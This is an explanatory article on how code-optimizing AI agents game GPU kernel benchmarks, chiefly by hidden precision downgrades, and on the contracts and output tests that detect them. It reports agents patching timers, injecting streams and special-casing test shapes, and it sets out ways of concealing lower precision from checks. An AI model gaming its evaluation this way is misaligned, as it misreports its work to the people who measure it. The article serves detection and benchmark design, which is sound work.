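# How code-optimizing AI agents can hide reduced precision, and which checks still detect it

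## Why reduced precision pays, and how often agents use it

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels, so a faster kernel saves money, but writing one by hand takes an expert. Researchers have started to give this work to coding agents, language models that write a program, run it, read the results and try again.

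The setup is nearly always the same. The agent receives a reference, a trusted implementation of the operation that is usually a few lines of PyTorch (a Python library for neural networks), and submits a kernel. A test program, the harness, runs both on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ by too much, the submission scores nothing. Otherwise, the harness times the kernel, and a shorter time gives a higher score. KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues released in 2025, works this way on 250 problems, and much of the later research builds on it.

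Some groups also use the score to train the model, by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well before. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used the plain ratio of the reference's run time to the kernel's. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, added a small bonus for a correct answer:

score = 0.3 + (baseline time / kernel time) if the kernel is correct, and 0 otherwise

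So a correct kernel that runs twice as fast as the baseline earns a reward of 2.3. *CUDA Agent* (2026) uses four fixed reward levels (−1, 1, 2 and 3) instead of a ratio, depending on correctness and speed.

None of these formulas rewards accuracy beyond the pass mark. If the reference computes with seven decimal digits and the comparison checks only the first three, an agent can give up the other four without lowering its score, and its score rises if this makes the kernel faster.

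### Number formats and the tolerance

A computer stores a real number in much the way a scientist writes one: a sign, some digits and a power, except that the digits are binary and the power is a power of two. The digits form the significand and the power is the exponent. More bits in the significand mean finer steps between neighboring numbers. More bits in the exponent mean a wider range. Four formats matter for most of the evidence on agents:

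| Format | Bytes in memory | Significand bits | Range (smallest normal number to largest) | Unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | 24 | 1.2 × 10^-38 to 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^-24, about 0.00000006 |
| TF32 | 4 | 11 | about the same as FP32 | 2^-11, about 0.0005 |
| FP16 | 2 | 11 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | 2^-11, about 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 2 | 8 | about the same as FP32 | 2^-8, about 0.004 |

The significand column includes a leading 1 that the formats don't store, so FP32 stores 23 bits and BF16 stores 7. Unit roundoff is the largest relative error from rounding one number to the format, and it equals 2^-p for p significand bits. For example, one third becomes 0.33333334 in FP32, about 0.33325 in FP16 and about 0.33398 in BF16.

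Unlike the other formats, TF32 is a way of multiplying numbers, not really a way of storing them. NVIDIA GPUs since the A100 can multiply matrices of ordinary 32-bit numbers using only 11 bits of each significand, but the numbers still take up four bytes each.

A precision downgrade means computing in a lower-precision format than the task allows. Often the kernel converts the result back at the end, so an FP32 task still gets an FP32 output, but the conversion doesn't recover the digits lost to rounding.

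Whether the harness notices depends on the tolerance. The usual test accepts an output if every element satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is the absolute part of the allowance and rtol the relative part. KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for FP32. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, raised this to 0.001, because a perfectly honest kernel that adds up a million numbers in a different order from the reference can miss the tighter limit. The change matters a lot for FP16. Take a correct output of about 1. Rounding it to FP16 can move it by up to 0.0005. KernelBench's setting allows a difference of 0.0002, so the harness will catch some of these roundings, but the looser setting allows 0.002 and a single rounding always passes.

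In a real downgrade, the errors from many roundings add up, so a tolerance test can detect some downgrades. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that errors in BF16 matrix products were about 1,000 times larger than in FP32, and that both grew with the size of the matrix. But *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that benchmarks typically set atol and rtol ten to a thousand times looser than the kernel's actual error.

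### Where the speed comes from

A kernel has two basic jobs: it moves numbers between memory and the processor, and it does arithmetic on them. The two can overlap, so the slower one sets the limit:

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations / arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved / memory speed)

Lower precision can speed up both memory transfers and arithmetic. A BF16 number takes two bytes where an FP32 number takes four, so the same memory connection can carry twice as many numbers in the same time. GPUs also have special units for matrix products, called tensor cores, which are much faster than the ordinary arithmetic units but require narrower inputs. The lecture slides of Stanford CS348K (2026) give figures for the A100, whose cores each have 64 ordinary FP32 units and four tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies an 8 × 4 block of numbers by a 4 × 8 block, which takes 256 multiply-adds.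 The four together therefore do 1,024 multiply-adds in the time the ordinary units do 64, or sixteen times as many. The input blocks have to be in FP16, although the tensor core adds up the products in FP32.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in BF16 on a newer GPU, the H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the tensor cores can do about 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices once and writing the result once moves about 96 megabytes, which needs only 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second, so the arithmetic is the bottleneck.

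Doing the same product in FP32 on the ordinary units doubles the bytes, which raises the memory time to about 0.06 milliseconds. The ordinary units have roughly a fifteenth of the tensor cores' speed, so the arithmetic time rises to about 2 milliseconds. An agent speeding up an FP32 matrix product can therefore gain a factor of up to fifteen by switching to the tensor cores, far more than it could expect from better FP32 code.

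Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on KernelBench against PyTorch, first with the PyTorch baseline in ordinary FP32 and then with TF32 turned on, which takes one line of code. On Level 2 of the benchmark (chains of several operations), the kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 1.67 times the baseline's speed to 0.88 times. The kernels were the same in both comparisons, but TF32 sped up the baseline by letting it use tensor cores.

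Reduced precision doesn't speed up every kernel, though. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does almost no arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. If the harness supplies FP32 inputs and requires FP32 outputs, the kernel has to read and write four bytes per number, and computing in FP16 saves nothing. In a longer chain of operations, the kernel can save bytes by storing intermediate results in a narrower format. Downgrades should therefore occur mostly in matrix products, convolutions and long chains.

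This leads to a rule that is very useful for detection: removing digits in software saves no time unless fewer bytes move or faster units do the arithmetic. Suppose a kernel sets the last 13 bits of every FP32 number to zero. Each number now has the accuracy of TF32. But it still takes four bytes, and if it still goes through an FP32 unit, that unit takes exactly as long as before. The kernel has even become a little slower, because clearing the bits is extra work. A downgrade that pays has to change either the data that the kernel moves or the instructions that it executes, and someone can look for both. (An agent can also lose accuracy by doing less arithmetic. *MKEvolve* lists a kernel bug of this type, a cheap approximation in place of GELU, a common neural-network function. That is a different shortcut, which can save time without any change of format.)

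### How often agents do it

The best count comes from *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 235 problems that NVIDIA released in March 2026. The team used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models, then selected the problems from those. All the problems run on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. BF16 is the main format in 107 problems and FP32 in 79, and most of the rest use formats narrower than BF16.

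The "SOL" stands for speed of light, meaning the shortest time in which the hardware could do the job, which Lin and colleagues estimate with the formula above. A kernel's score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

where T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the time of a baseline and T_SOL the hardware limit. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the limit gives 1. A kernel that fails the correctness test gets 0.

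To get strong baselines, Lin and colleagues ran a multi-agent optimizer. For each problem, several agents worked independently on the PyTorch reference, within a fixed budget of time and money and using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. After each round, the optimizer showed the valid solutions to the next group of agents, which could build on them. A trick that passed as valid in one round could spread in the next. At the end, the optimizer kept the fastest valid solution.

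The harness and a language model acting as a judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation. The most common method was the precision downgrade, with 259 submissions, or 6.4% of the total. Lin and colleagues pair each exploit with a defense:

| Exploit | Submissions flagged | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade: computing in FP16 and converting to FP32 | 259 (6.4%) | Tighter numerical tolerances |
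| Monkey patching: replacing the functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) | Checking the memory addresses of those functions before and after the run |
| Stream injection: putting work in a GPU queue that the timer misses | 100 (2.5%) | No use of multiple queues |
| Reusing a stored output during timing | 67 (1.6%) | Fresh copies of the inputs, changing memory addresses, the judge |
| Forking: running work in parallel through a PyTorch feature | Less frequent | The judge |
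| One-time correctness: skipping the work after the first check | Less frequent | Several checks with random inputs |
| Thread injection: moving work to a background thread | Less frequent | Counting threads |
| Lazy evaluation: returning an object that computes only when the harness compares it | No count given | Accepting only ordinary PyTorch tensors |

The harness also runs each submission in its own process, empties the GPU's cache before every timed run and locks the clock speed. A person reviews any kernel that might become a baseline.

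The defense against precision downgrades is weaker than most of the others because it relies on a tolerance, which only limits how far the output may deviate. A downgrade with a small enough error passes. By contrast, checking that a timing function still has its original address, or counting threads, gives a definite answer. Lin and colleagues permit some downcasting, so the 259 cases are the ones that broke their rule.

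The 6.4% figure may understate the problem. It counts only detected downgrades, and nobody knows how many went undetected. It is also an average over all the problems, including those that start in low precision and so have little left to cut. FP32 problems make up about a third of the benchmark. If they accounted for about a third of the submissions and nearly all of the downgrades, their rate was closer to 19%. This is a rough guess, because Lin and colleagues don't publish that breakdown.

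However, it is a single benchmark with a single optimizer, and other groups have seen different behavior. Li and colleagues found that 82 of their 250 generated kernels exploited a timing flaw, which produced a false average speedup of 18 times. The four kinds of cheating they describe don't include lower precision, and neither do the four common patterns in *KernelBench v0.1*. A plausible reason is that agents end up with whatever gives the largest measured speedup in a given harness, and an agent that can exploit a broken timer doesn't need to lower precision. If so, precision downgrades should become a larger share of the cheating as developers fix the cruder flaws in their harnesses.

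### Four ways of hiding a downgrade

A plain downgrade is easy to spot because the kernel converts its inputs to FP16 and its result back to FP32, so anyone who searches the source for "FP16" will find it. There are at least four ways the change could be harder to see, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

One is the indirect library call, where the submitted code contains no low-precision arithmetic. It calls a library for a matrix product, and a setting elsewhere decides the precision. Zhang and colleagues warn that a kernel that turns on TF32 internally will look dramatically faster, even though it only matches the speed PyTorch users routinely get. Agents often call a library instead of writing a kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the usual tricks, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes kernels that just called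 the baseline operation again. Such calls may have nothing to do with precision, so using them to hide a downgrade is hypothetical on this evidence.

In input-dependent switching, the code chooses its precision or algorithm from the shape or values of its input, so a test runs only the branch that its inputs trigger. Agents have done this, though the clearest published case doesn't involve precision. Zhang and colleagues found a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that checked whether the input had exactly the test's dimensions, 4096 × 393,216. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which was correct only because the test used no negative numbers. For any other shape, it ran a proper kernel. The harness measured a 374-fold speedup. A hypothetical version that computed in BF16 instead of returning the input would be a hidden downgrade.

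Inline assembly puts low-level instructions, written in PTX on NVIDIA GPUs, directly into a kernel's source. The precision then depends on the choice of instruction, and a search for the usual type names can miss it. Models do write PTX, and *PTXBench* (2026) is a benchmark for it, but there they write it for ordinary optimization, as experts do. Using PTX to conceal lower precision is hypothetical too. The optimizer in *SOL-ExecBench* worked only with PyTorch and standard Python packages, so its counts are little evidence about this route, although Lin and colleagues did see other submissions with compiled machine code embedded in them.

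The last one is masking off low-order bits, where the code sets the final bits of an FP32 number to zero without naming another format. There seems to be no published case of an agent doing this. By the rule above, masking saves no time by itself, so it would make sense only as preparation for another step, such as passing the number to a faster unit that reads only the remaining bits.

### Hiding without intent

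The word "hiding" here describes an effect of selection by reward, which can arise without agents knowing they are cheating or intending to cover their tracks.

Baronio and colleagues explain how training can reinforce a shortcut even when its score is modest. In their single-turn training, the model writes 16 kernels for a task, and the training algorithm measures how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average. If 15 kernels fail and get 0 while one passes through a shortcut, that one is nearly four standard deviations above the average, however low its score, and the update pushes the model strongly toward it. They saw this with smaller models that couldn't yet write correct kernels, so the hacked kernels were probably the only ones to earn any reward.

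If a check rejects obvious downgrades, those submissions score 0. Honest kernels and downgrades that the check misses still score, so training favors both. After enough rounds, the remaining downgrades are hard to detect, even if the model never represented the check. This is still an inference for precision in particular, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports seeing the general pattern. After its researchers patched known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect.

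Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU kernel deliberate because its condition matched the test's dimensions exactly and it kept a correct kernel as a fallback. Their argument is fair, and the condition probably wasn't an accident. But the prompt showed the model both the dimensions and how the test generated its inputs, and fitting a kernel to known dimensions is normal practice, so the code alone isn't enough to establish what the model was doing.

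Some exploits don't need training, and some are just bugs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports kernels that passed KernelBench's tolerance check on problems with very small outputs, with no optimization pressure on the model. Wafer, a company that builds kernel-writing agents, describes in its *Case Study* (2026) a kernel that requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the GPU had. The kernel read from the wrong place in memory and returned garbage. The correct outputs were around 0.00006, so the garbage stayed within the tolerance of 0.001, and the harness recorded a 104x speedup.

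## Deciding which reduced precision is allowed

The count of 259 precision downgrades in *SOL-ExecBench* depends on that benchmark's rule. For example, a kernel might compute an FP32 matrix product in TF32 and return FP32 numbers. This violates a rule requiring FP32 arithmetic throughout, but it may be a valid optimization if outputs only have to be within 0.001 of the reference. A detector that flags this kernel is right under the first rule and raises a false alarm under the second, so nobody can state its error rate until the rule is written.

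This written rule is called a precision contract, and there are two kinds. An error rule limits how far the result may be from the correct one but allows any method of computing it. A format rule limits which number formats and roundings the kernel may use internally.

### Error rules and format rules

An error rule matches what most users care about, and a harness can test it just by running the kernel. But a test covers only the inputs it tries, and someone has to pick the limit. That choice can change the results a lot. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 problems (single operations) that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its mean speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The mean rose even though the kernels were no better, because the stricter limit mostly removed problems with long sums, where the model's kernels were slow.

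A reviewer can check a format rule by reading the operations, without having to find an input that exposes the problem. But the right formats don't guarantee an accurate result. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for GroupNorm, an operation that rescales groups of numbers by their mean and variance. The kernel worked in FP32, as a format rule would require, but computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when those two numbers are large and nearly equal. On the standard inputs the error stayed below 0.0001. When the researchers multiplied the inputs by three, it reached 0.236, which would exceed any sensible error limit.

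### Writing the rule down

"Use FP32" is not yet a format rule, because a kernel rounds numbers in many places. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives a more exact form, the precision plan. It belongs to numoracle, a tool that works out from the plan how much error each output may have. The plan goes with a reference program that states the intended mathematics, and it fixes four things:

- the format of every stored intermediate result and every output
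- the format in which each sum accumulates
- any step that squeezes numbers into a very narrow format with a shared scale factor
- the accuracy of functions such as the exponential

Shi's example is RMSNorm, which divides each row of a matrix by its root mean square and multiplies the result by a set of weights. In the BF16 version, the kernel sums the squares and does the division and square root in FP32. It then rounds the normalized row to BF16, multiplies it by the weights and rounds the output to BF16. A kernel that summed the squares in BF16 would have the same input and output types but break the plan.

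The plan allows the kernel to add numbers in any order and divide the work into blocks in any way. It also allows a fused multiply-add, which skips the rounding between a multiplication and an addition. A kernel may add extra rounding only if the plan lists it. For example, a kernel may split a long sum into pieces, but the plan must list any narrower format used to store the partial sums.

Shi also distinguishes accuracy mode, where the standard is the intended mathematics, from parity mode, where the standard includes chosen roundings of a trusted implementation. A contract has to specify which standard applies, because in parity mode a kernel can be wrong for being too accurate. For example, the Liger-Kernel library's kernel for GEGLU, a neural-network function, was more accurate than the Hugging Face implementation it was supposed to match, so the library's developers changed it.

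A precision plan covers the arithmetic. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, proposes a format for the whole agreement, with eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, the conditions on the inputs, the required relation between output and reference, the tolerance, the reference itself, the test procedure, and the pattern that a violation would produce. Veit's case for writing all this down is the phrase "supports FP8", where FP8 means 8-bit floating point. It fits at least four kinds of kernel:

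- FP8 inputs and outputs, with sums in FP16
- FP8 inputs, sums in FP32 and BF16 outputs
- FP8 inputs and outputs with sums in FP32, except that the kernel silently switches to BF16 for awkward shapes
- an attention kernel with FP8 inputs and outputs that computes one step, the softmax, in FP32

By Veit's estimate, no two of these agree more closely than about 0.01, and all four descriptions are honest.

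One of Veit's twelve contract classes directly addresses hidden downgrades. It requires every intermediate sum to stay in the declared format and the result to be within one ULP (the gap between neighboring numbers in that format) of the exact sum. Read literally, this is too strict for ordinary FP32 code. In Veit's measurements on an H100, FP32 products of random 16,384 × 16,384 matrices differed from an FP64 (64-bit) reference by up to 0.005. Typical outputs are around 128 in size, where neighboring FP32 numbers are about 0.00001 apart, so the largest errors were hundreds of ULPs. The proposed test also uses inputs large enough to overflow a narrow accumulator, which exposes FP16 but not BF16, because BF16 has about the same range as FP32.

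Veit's framework has a good remedy for such mistakes. Every contract must come with one implementation that obeys it and another that breaks it but passes basic tests. If both pass or both fail the test procedure, the contract or the procedure is wrong. Testing an ordinary FP32 product would have shown immediately that the one-ULP limit was wrong.

### Emulated precision

Emulated precision, where a kernel combines several low-precision operations to get the accuracy of a higher-precision one, is the hardest case for a format rule. The kernel keeps the digits that rounding removes and multiplies them separately.

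Suppose a kernel has to square one third, which is 0.33333334 in FP32. Rounding this to TF32 gives a main part of 0.33325195 and leaves a remainder of 0.00008139, which the kernel stores as a second TF32 number. It then multiplies the parts:

| Product | Value |
|---|---|
| main × main | 0.1110569 |
| main × remainder | 0.0000271 |
| remainder × main | 0.0000271 |
| Sum | 0.1111111 |

A plain TF32 kernel would return only the first product, which is off by about 0.05%. The sum of all three products is correct to seven digits. The three-product kernel leaves out the fourth product, remainder × remainder, because it's only about 0.000000007.

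Ootomo and Yokota (2022), in *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, developed this three-product method for whole matrices. Earlier versions also kept the remainders but lost accuracy as the matrices grew. Ootomo and Yokota found that the main cause was that tensor cores round running sums toward zero, so the errors accumulated in one direction. They moved the main addition to the ordinary FP32 units, which round to the nearest number, and multiplied the remainders by 2^11 to keep them from becoming too small to store. The result matched ordinary FP32 accuracy in their tests and ran at 33 trillion operations a second on an A100, whose FP32 units peak at 19.5 trillion. A version with FP16 parts reached 51 trillion, but only for a limited range of input magnitudes. An error rule therefore has to specify the range of inputs it covers.

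BF16 has only 8 significand bits, so an FP32 number with 24 bits needs three parts:

a = a₀ + 2^-8 × a₁ + 2^-16 × a₂

This split is exact. Multiplying three parts of one number by three parts of another gives nine products, so the method is usually called BF16x9. Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*, tested NVIDIA's implementation on its GB200 system, where BF16 tensor cores have 28 times the peak speed of FP32 units. With nine products, the speedup should be about 28 / 9 = 3.1, and the best measured speedup was 3. Emulation was slower for small or thin matrices, where memory is the bottleneck.

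BF16x9 was at least as accurate as FP32 in most of the tests run by its researchers. They multiplied 10,000 pairs of random matrices at each of several levels of difficulty, and the emulated results had a lower average error than FP32. They also applied a transformation and its inverse 1,000 times in a weather model. BF16x9 was about as accurate as FP32 there, while a three-product TF32 method was less accurate for wind velocities. The researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, but the result is plausible because the BF16 split loses nothing, while the TF32 split can lose the last bit. Because emulated methods differ in this way, they aren't all guaranteed to match FP32 accuracy, and each needs its own test.

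The Ozaki scheme generalizes the idea by cutting each number into as many pieces as the target accuracy requires. The pieces can be integers. Ootomo and Yokota note that an early tensor-core version was much slower than ordinary FP32, so its main use is FP64. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes how the company's standard matrix library emulates FP64 products on 8-bit integer units. The library examines the inputs, chooses how much precision the emulation needs, and returns to native FP64 if emulation wouldn't help. It has a legitimate reason to switch methods based on the inputs. A format rule that lists only forbidden floating-point types would miss this emulation because the narrow arithmetic uses integers.

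Emulation can meet a tight error rule while breaking a rule that allows only FP32 arithmetic. The table compares it with the other cases:

| Kernel | Tight error rule | FP32 arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 product with a different order of addition | Meets it | Meets it |
| BF16x9 product | Meets it | Breaks it |
| FP32 GroupNorm with the poor variance formula | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Plain BF16 product, converted to FP32 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

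A strict format rule can still make sense, for instance if results have to match an older system. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* documentation states that BF16x9 emulation gives the same or better accuracy, but that its results don't comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. It also says users can turn emulation on through an environment variable, without changing their code. So a contract that covers only the submitted source doesn't determine which arithmetic runs.

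### Where two benchmarks drew the line

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin and colleagues permit downcasting "when input and output data types match and tight tolerances are met", because some FP32 problems don't need all 32 bits. The rule limits error and adds a condition on the input and output types. It's a reasonable compromise, since it allows emulation and doesn't penalize harmless reductions in precision.

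The wording is ambiguous, though. "Match" could mean that the types agree with the problem's specification or that the input type equals the output type. "Tight" depends on the atol, rtol and fraction of elements that must pass, which are stored separately for each workload. For BF16 and FP32 problems, Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs and multiply that by 1.25. Veit objects to tolerances taken from one implementation's measured error because they give no independent information about what accuracy the task needs. The objection is fair, but a limit close to the reference's real error is much harder for lower-precision code to meet than a round number like 0.001.

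In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues instead changed the baseline to TF32 and added hidden correctness tests with inputs of different sizes and signs. With both changes, the mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88 over the whole benchmark. The baseline explains most of the fall where matrix products dominate. On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

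If the baseline runs in FP32 with TF32 turned off, an agent can get a speedup just by switching formats, because the two runs use different precisions. Suppose a library takes 10 milliseconds to compute a matrix product in FP32 and 2 milliseconds in TF32. An agent that calls the same library with TF32 on gets a speedup of 5 without improving any code. Against a TF32 baseline, the same submission correctly gets a speedup of 1.

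But the new baseline doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent that stays in FP32 now scores 0.2 and can still multiply its score by five by switching to TF32. A TF32 baseline is therefore fair only if the contract openly allows TF32. If the contract forbids it, the baseline has to run without it too. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which both sides used BF16, so neither could gain from tensor cores alone. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on Level 2 in that version, which suggests that models can beat PyTorch through better code when both use the same format.

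### A sample contract for an FP32 matrix product

Each output of a matrix product is a sum of k products, and the positive and negative ones may nearly cancel. The result is then small, but the rounding errors are not, so an error limit proportional to the result would reject legitimate kernels. It's better to make the limit proportional to S, the sum of the absolute values of the k products. Bayraktar and colleagues give the standard worst-case limit for FP32 as about k × u × S, where u is the unit roundoff, 2^-24.

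This limit is too loose to detect a downgrade. For k = 4096 and random inputs centered on zero, a plain TF32 product should typically be off by about 100 × u × S, far below the limit of 4096 × u × S. Errors in genuine FP32 code are also far below the worst case. The largest error in Veit's measurements, 0.005, works out to about 8 × u × S. The contract below allows twice that, 16 × u × S. This number is an example, and the contract's last clause checks it.

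1. The kernel computes C = A × B, where A is m × k and B is k × n, for all m, k and n from 1 to 16,384. A, B and C are in FP32. Every input is either zero or between 10^-16 and 10^16 in absolute value.
2. The harness draws test inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then multiplies each row of A and each column of B by a random power of two between 2^-17 and 2^17. It runs 20 tests, with shapes that it chooses after the agent submits the kernel.
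3. The harness computes the reference R and the sum S in FP64 from the same FP32 inputs. In every test, every element must satisfy |C − R| ≤ 16 × 2^-24 × S.
4. The kernel may multiply, add and store partial sums in FP32 or wider formats. It may use narrower units, including integer units, only for emulation: it must split each input into parts that add up to that input within a relative error of 2^-22, use every part in the result, and add the products either exactly or in FP32 or wider. Rounding an input to a narrower format and dropping the remainder breaks the contract, even if the output passes clause 3.
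5. Clause 4 applies to library calls, to library settings and to every branch of the code, including branches that the tests never run.
6. The baseline is the faster of two cuBLAS products on the same GPU, one in native FP32 and one with BF16x9 where the GPU supports it. TF32 is off for both.
7. Reviewers reject the kernel if any element fails clause 3, or if they can name an instruction, call or setting that breaks clause 4. They accept it if it passes clause 3 and they have established the arithmetic in every branch. Otherwise the verdict is "unverified", which earns no score but doesn't count as cheating.
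8. Before using the contract, the benchmark's owner confirms on each GPU model that both baselines in clause 6 pass clause 3 and that a plain TF32 product fails it. If not, the owner changes the limit and publishes the new one before anyone submits.

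## Testing the outputs for lost digits

Output tests are the usual way to enforce an error rule. They need no access to the source code, and they work regardless of how the kernel lost digits. But the result depends on the tolerance, the inputs and the reference, and tests that use common choices for all three miss large losses.

### What KernelBench's tolerance misses

Some papers give KernelBench's FP32 tolerance (both atol and rtol) as 0.01 and others as 0.0001 because the limit has changed over time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* quotes the current code, which uses 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, identify 0.01 as the limit at the time of the original KernelBench paper. They applied both limits to 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system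 had already accepted, and 93.7% passed at 0.01 but only 84.6% at 0.0001.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two limits, using 668 kernels that earlier tests had flagged. With five random inputs, the 0.01 limit caught 109 of them and the stricter FP32 limit caught 160, so most still passed even under the stricter limit.

The best measurement of what such a test misses uses the older limit. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, deliberately introduced faults into correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They wrote 124 rules, each making one small change to the code, and used them to produce 10,303 altered kernels. They discarded those that didn't compile or were no different from the original, then kept only the kernels for which they could find a valid input that produced a wrong answer, which left 7,384.

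KernelBench's own test, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of these. The rate varied a lot by type of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Faults counted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus instead of minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Reading along the wrong axis | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Choosing the wrong one of two equal maxima | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the last element | 1,735 | 22.9% |
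| Synchronization | Threads that don't wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Adding up in FP16 | 271 | 78.6% |

Most of the precision faults come from one rule, which converts the kernel's output to FP16 before storing it. The test missed 169 of these 183 faults, or 92%. A high miss rate is expected because rounding to FP16 changes a number by at most 0.05%, well within a 1% tolerance. The test should catch the fault only when the number is too large for FP16 and becomes infinity. For the other precision faults, the miss rate works out to about 50%.

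The 78.6% isn't an estimate of how many downgrades by agents go undetected. The precision group includes mistakes such as a mistyped constant, and the kernels didn't use tensor cores, where a downgrade gains the most speed. The count also excludes any downgrade whose error stayed within the limit on every input the team tried.

When the correct outputs are tiny, as they were for Wafer's broken kernel, the absolute part of the tolerance hides almost any error. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes, as Du and colleagues point out, and so would any reduction in precision. The current FP32 limit of 0.0001 doesn't fix this, because it is still 40 times the average output.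 *How Much of a Real Workload* found that zeros pass on 4 of the first 60 problems in BF16 and on 2 in FP32.

The paper recommends dividing the error by the size of the whole output and checking known properties, such as whether each softmax row adds up to 1. One of its kernels had applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Every element was within the tolerance, but each row added up to 384. These checks catch kernels that skip the work, but they won't necessarily catch reduced precision. The proposed limit on the overall relative error is 2%, which is reasonable for the paper's BF16 tests but about five times the largest relative error from rounding one number to BF16.

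Du and colleagues also tested the improvements in *KernelBench-Verified*, whose test caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than KernelBench's. The hidden inputs accounted for 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance for 4.5. The tolerance is tighter relative to KernelBench's old 0.01, not its current FP32 limit.

The hidden inputs probably added so little because they are the original inputs multiplied by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. If the original numbers are all positive, the numbers in each version all have the same sign.

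### Why positive inputs hide lost digits

KernelBench draws its inputs uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Each output of a matrix product is a dot product. For 4,096 pairs of these inputs, the dot product is about 1,024, because each pair contributes 1/4 on average.

A kernel could also mask its inputs by keeping only the top 16 bits of every FP32 number. These are the sign, the exponent and the first 7 stored bits of the significand, so the result is a BF16 number. Masking always rounds toward zero, whereas ordinary conversion rounds to the nearest BF16 number. For example, masking turns one third into 0.33203, while ordinary conversion gives 0.33398.

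The average loss follows from the spacing of BF16 numbers:

1. Between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighboring BF16 numbers are 2^-7 × 2^e apart. Masking loses anything from nothing to a full gap, so the average loss is half a gap, or 2^-8 × 2^e.
2. The inputs in that range average 1.5 × 2^e. The average loss is therefore 2^-8 / 1.5, or 0.26% of the average input.
3. A product of two masked numbers loses about twice that, 0.52%.
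4. With positive data, every product is too small, so the errors can't cancel. The whole sum is about 0.52% too low, however long it is.

The kernel returns about 1,018.7 instead of 1,024, an error of 5.3. With absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01, the test allows an error of up to 0.01 + 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.25, so the output passes.

Rounding to the nearest number is much harder to detect on the same inputs, because some numbers go up and others down, so the errors mostly cancel. The table gives the typical error for both methods from rounding the inputs alone, assuming that the kernel adds up the products accurately.

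| Inputs converted to | Typical error | Tolerance 0.01 (allows 10.25) | Tolerance 0.001 (allows 1.025) | Tolerance 0.0001 (allows 0.1025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 by masking | −5.3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| BF16 by rounding | ±0.045 | Passes | Passes | About 2% of outputs fail |
| TF32 by masking | −0.67 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| TF32 by rounding | ±0.006 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

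A harness that requires every output to pass will still reject the rounded BF16 kernel at a tolerance of 0.0001, but the rounded TF32 kernel passes even KernelBench's current limit by a wide margin.

Masking leaves a clear trace in the direction of the errors. A harness can measure it with the mean signed error:

mean signed error = average of (output − reference) × sign of reference / average of |reference|

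Multiplying by the sign makes the test work for negative outputs too, because masking moves them up toward zero. Masked BF16 inputs give an error of about −0.52%. With ordinary rounding, a single output is typically off by only 0.004%, and the average over many outputs is even closer to zero.

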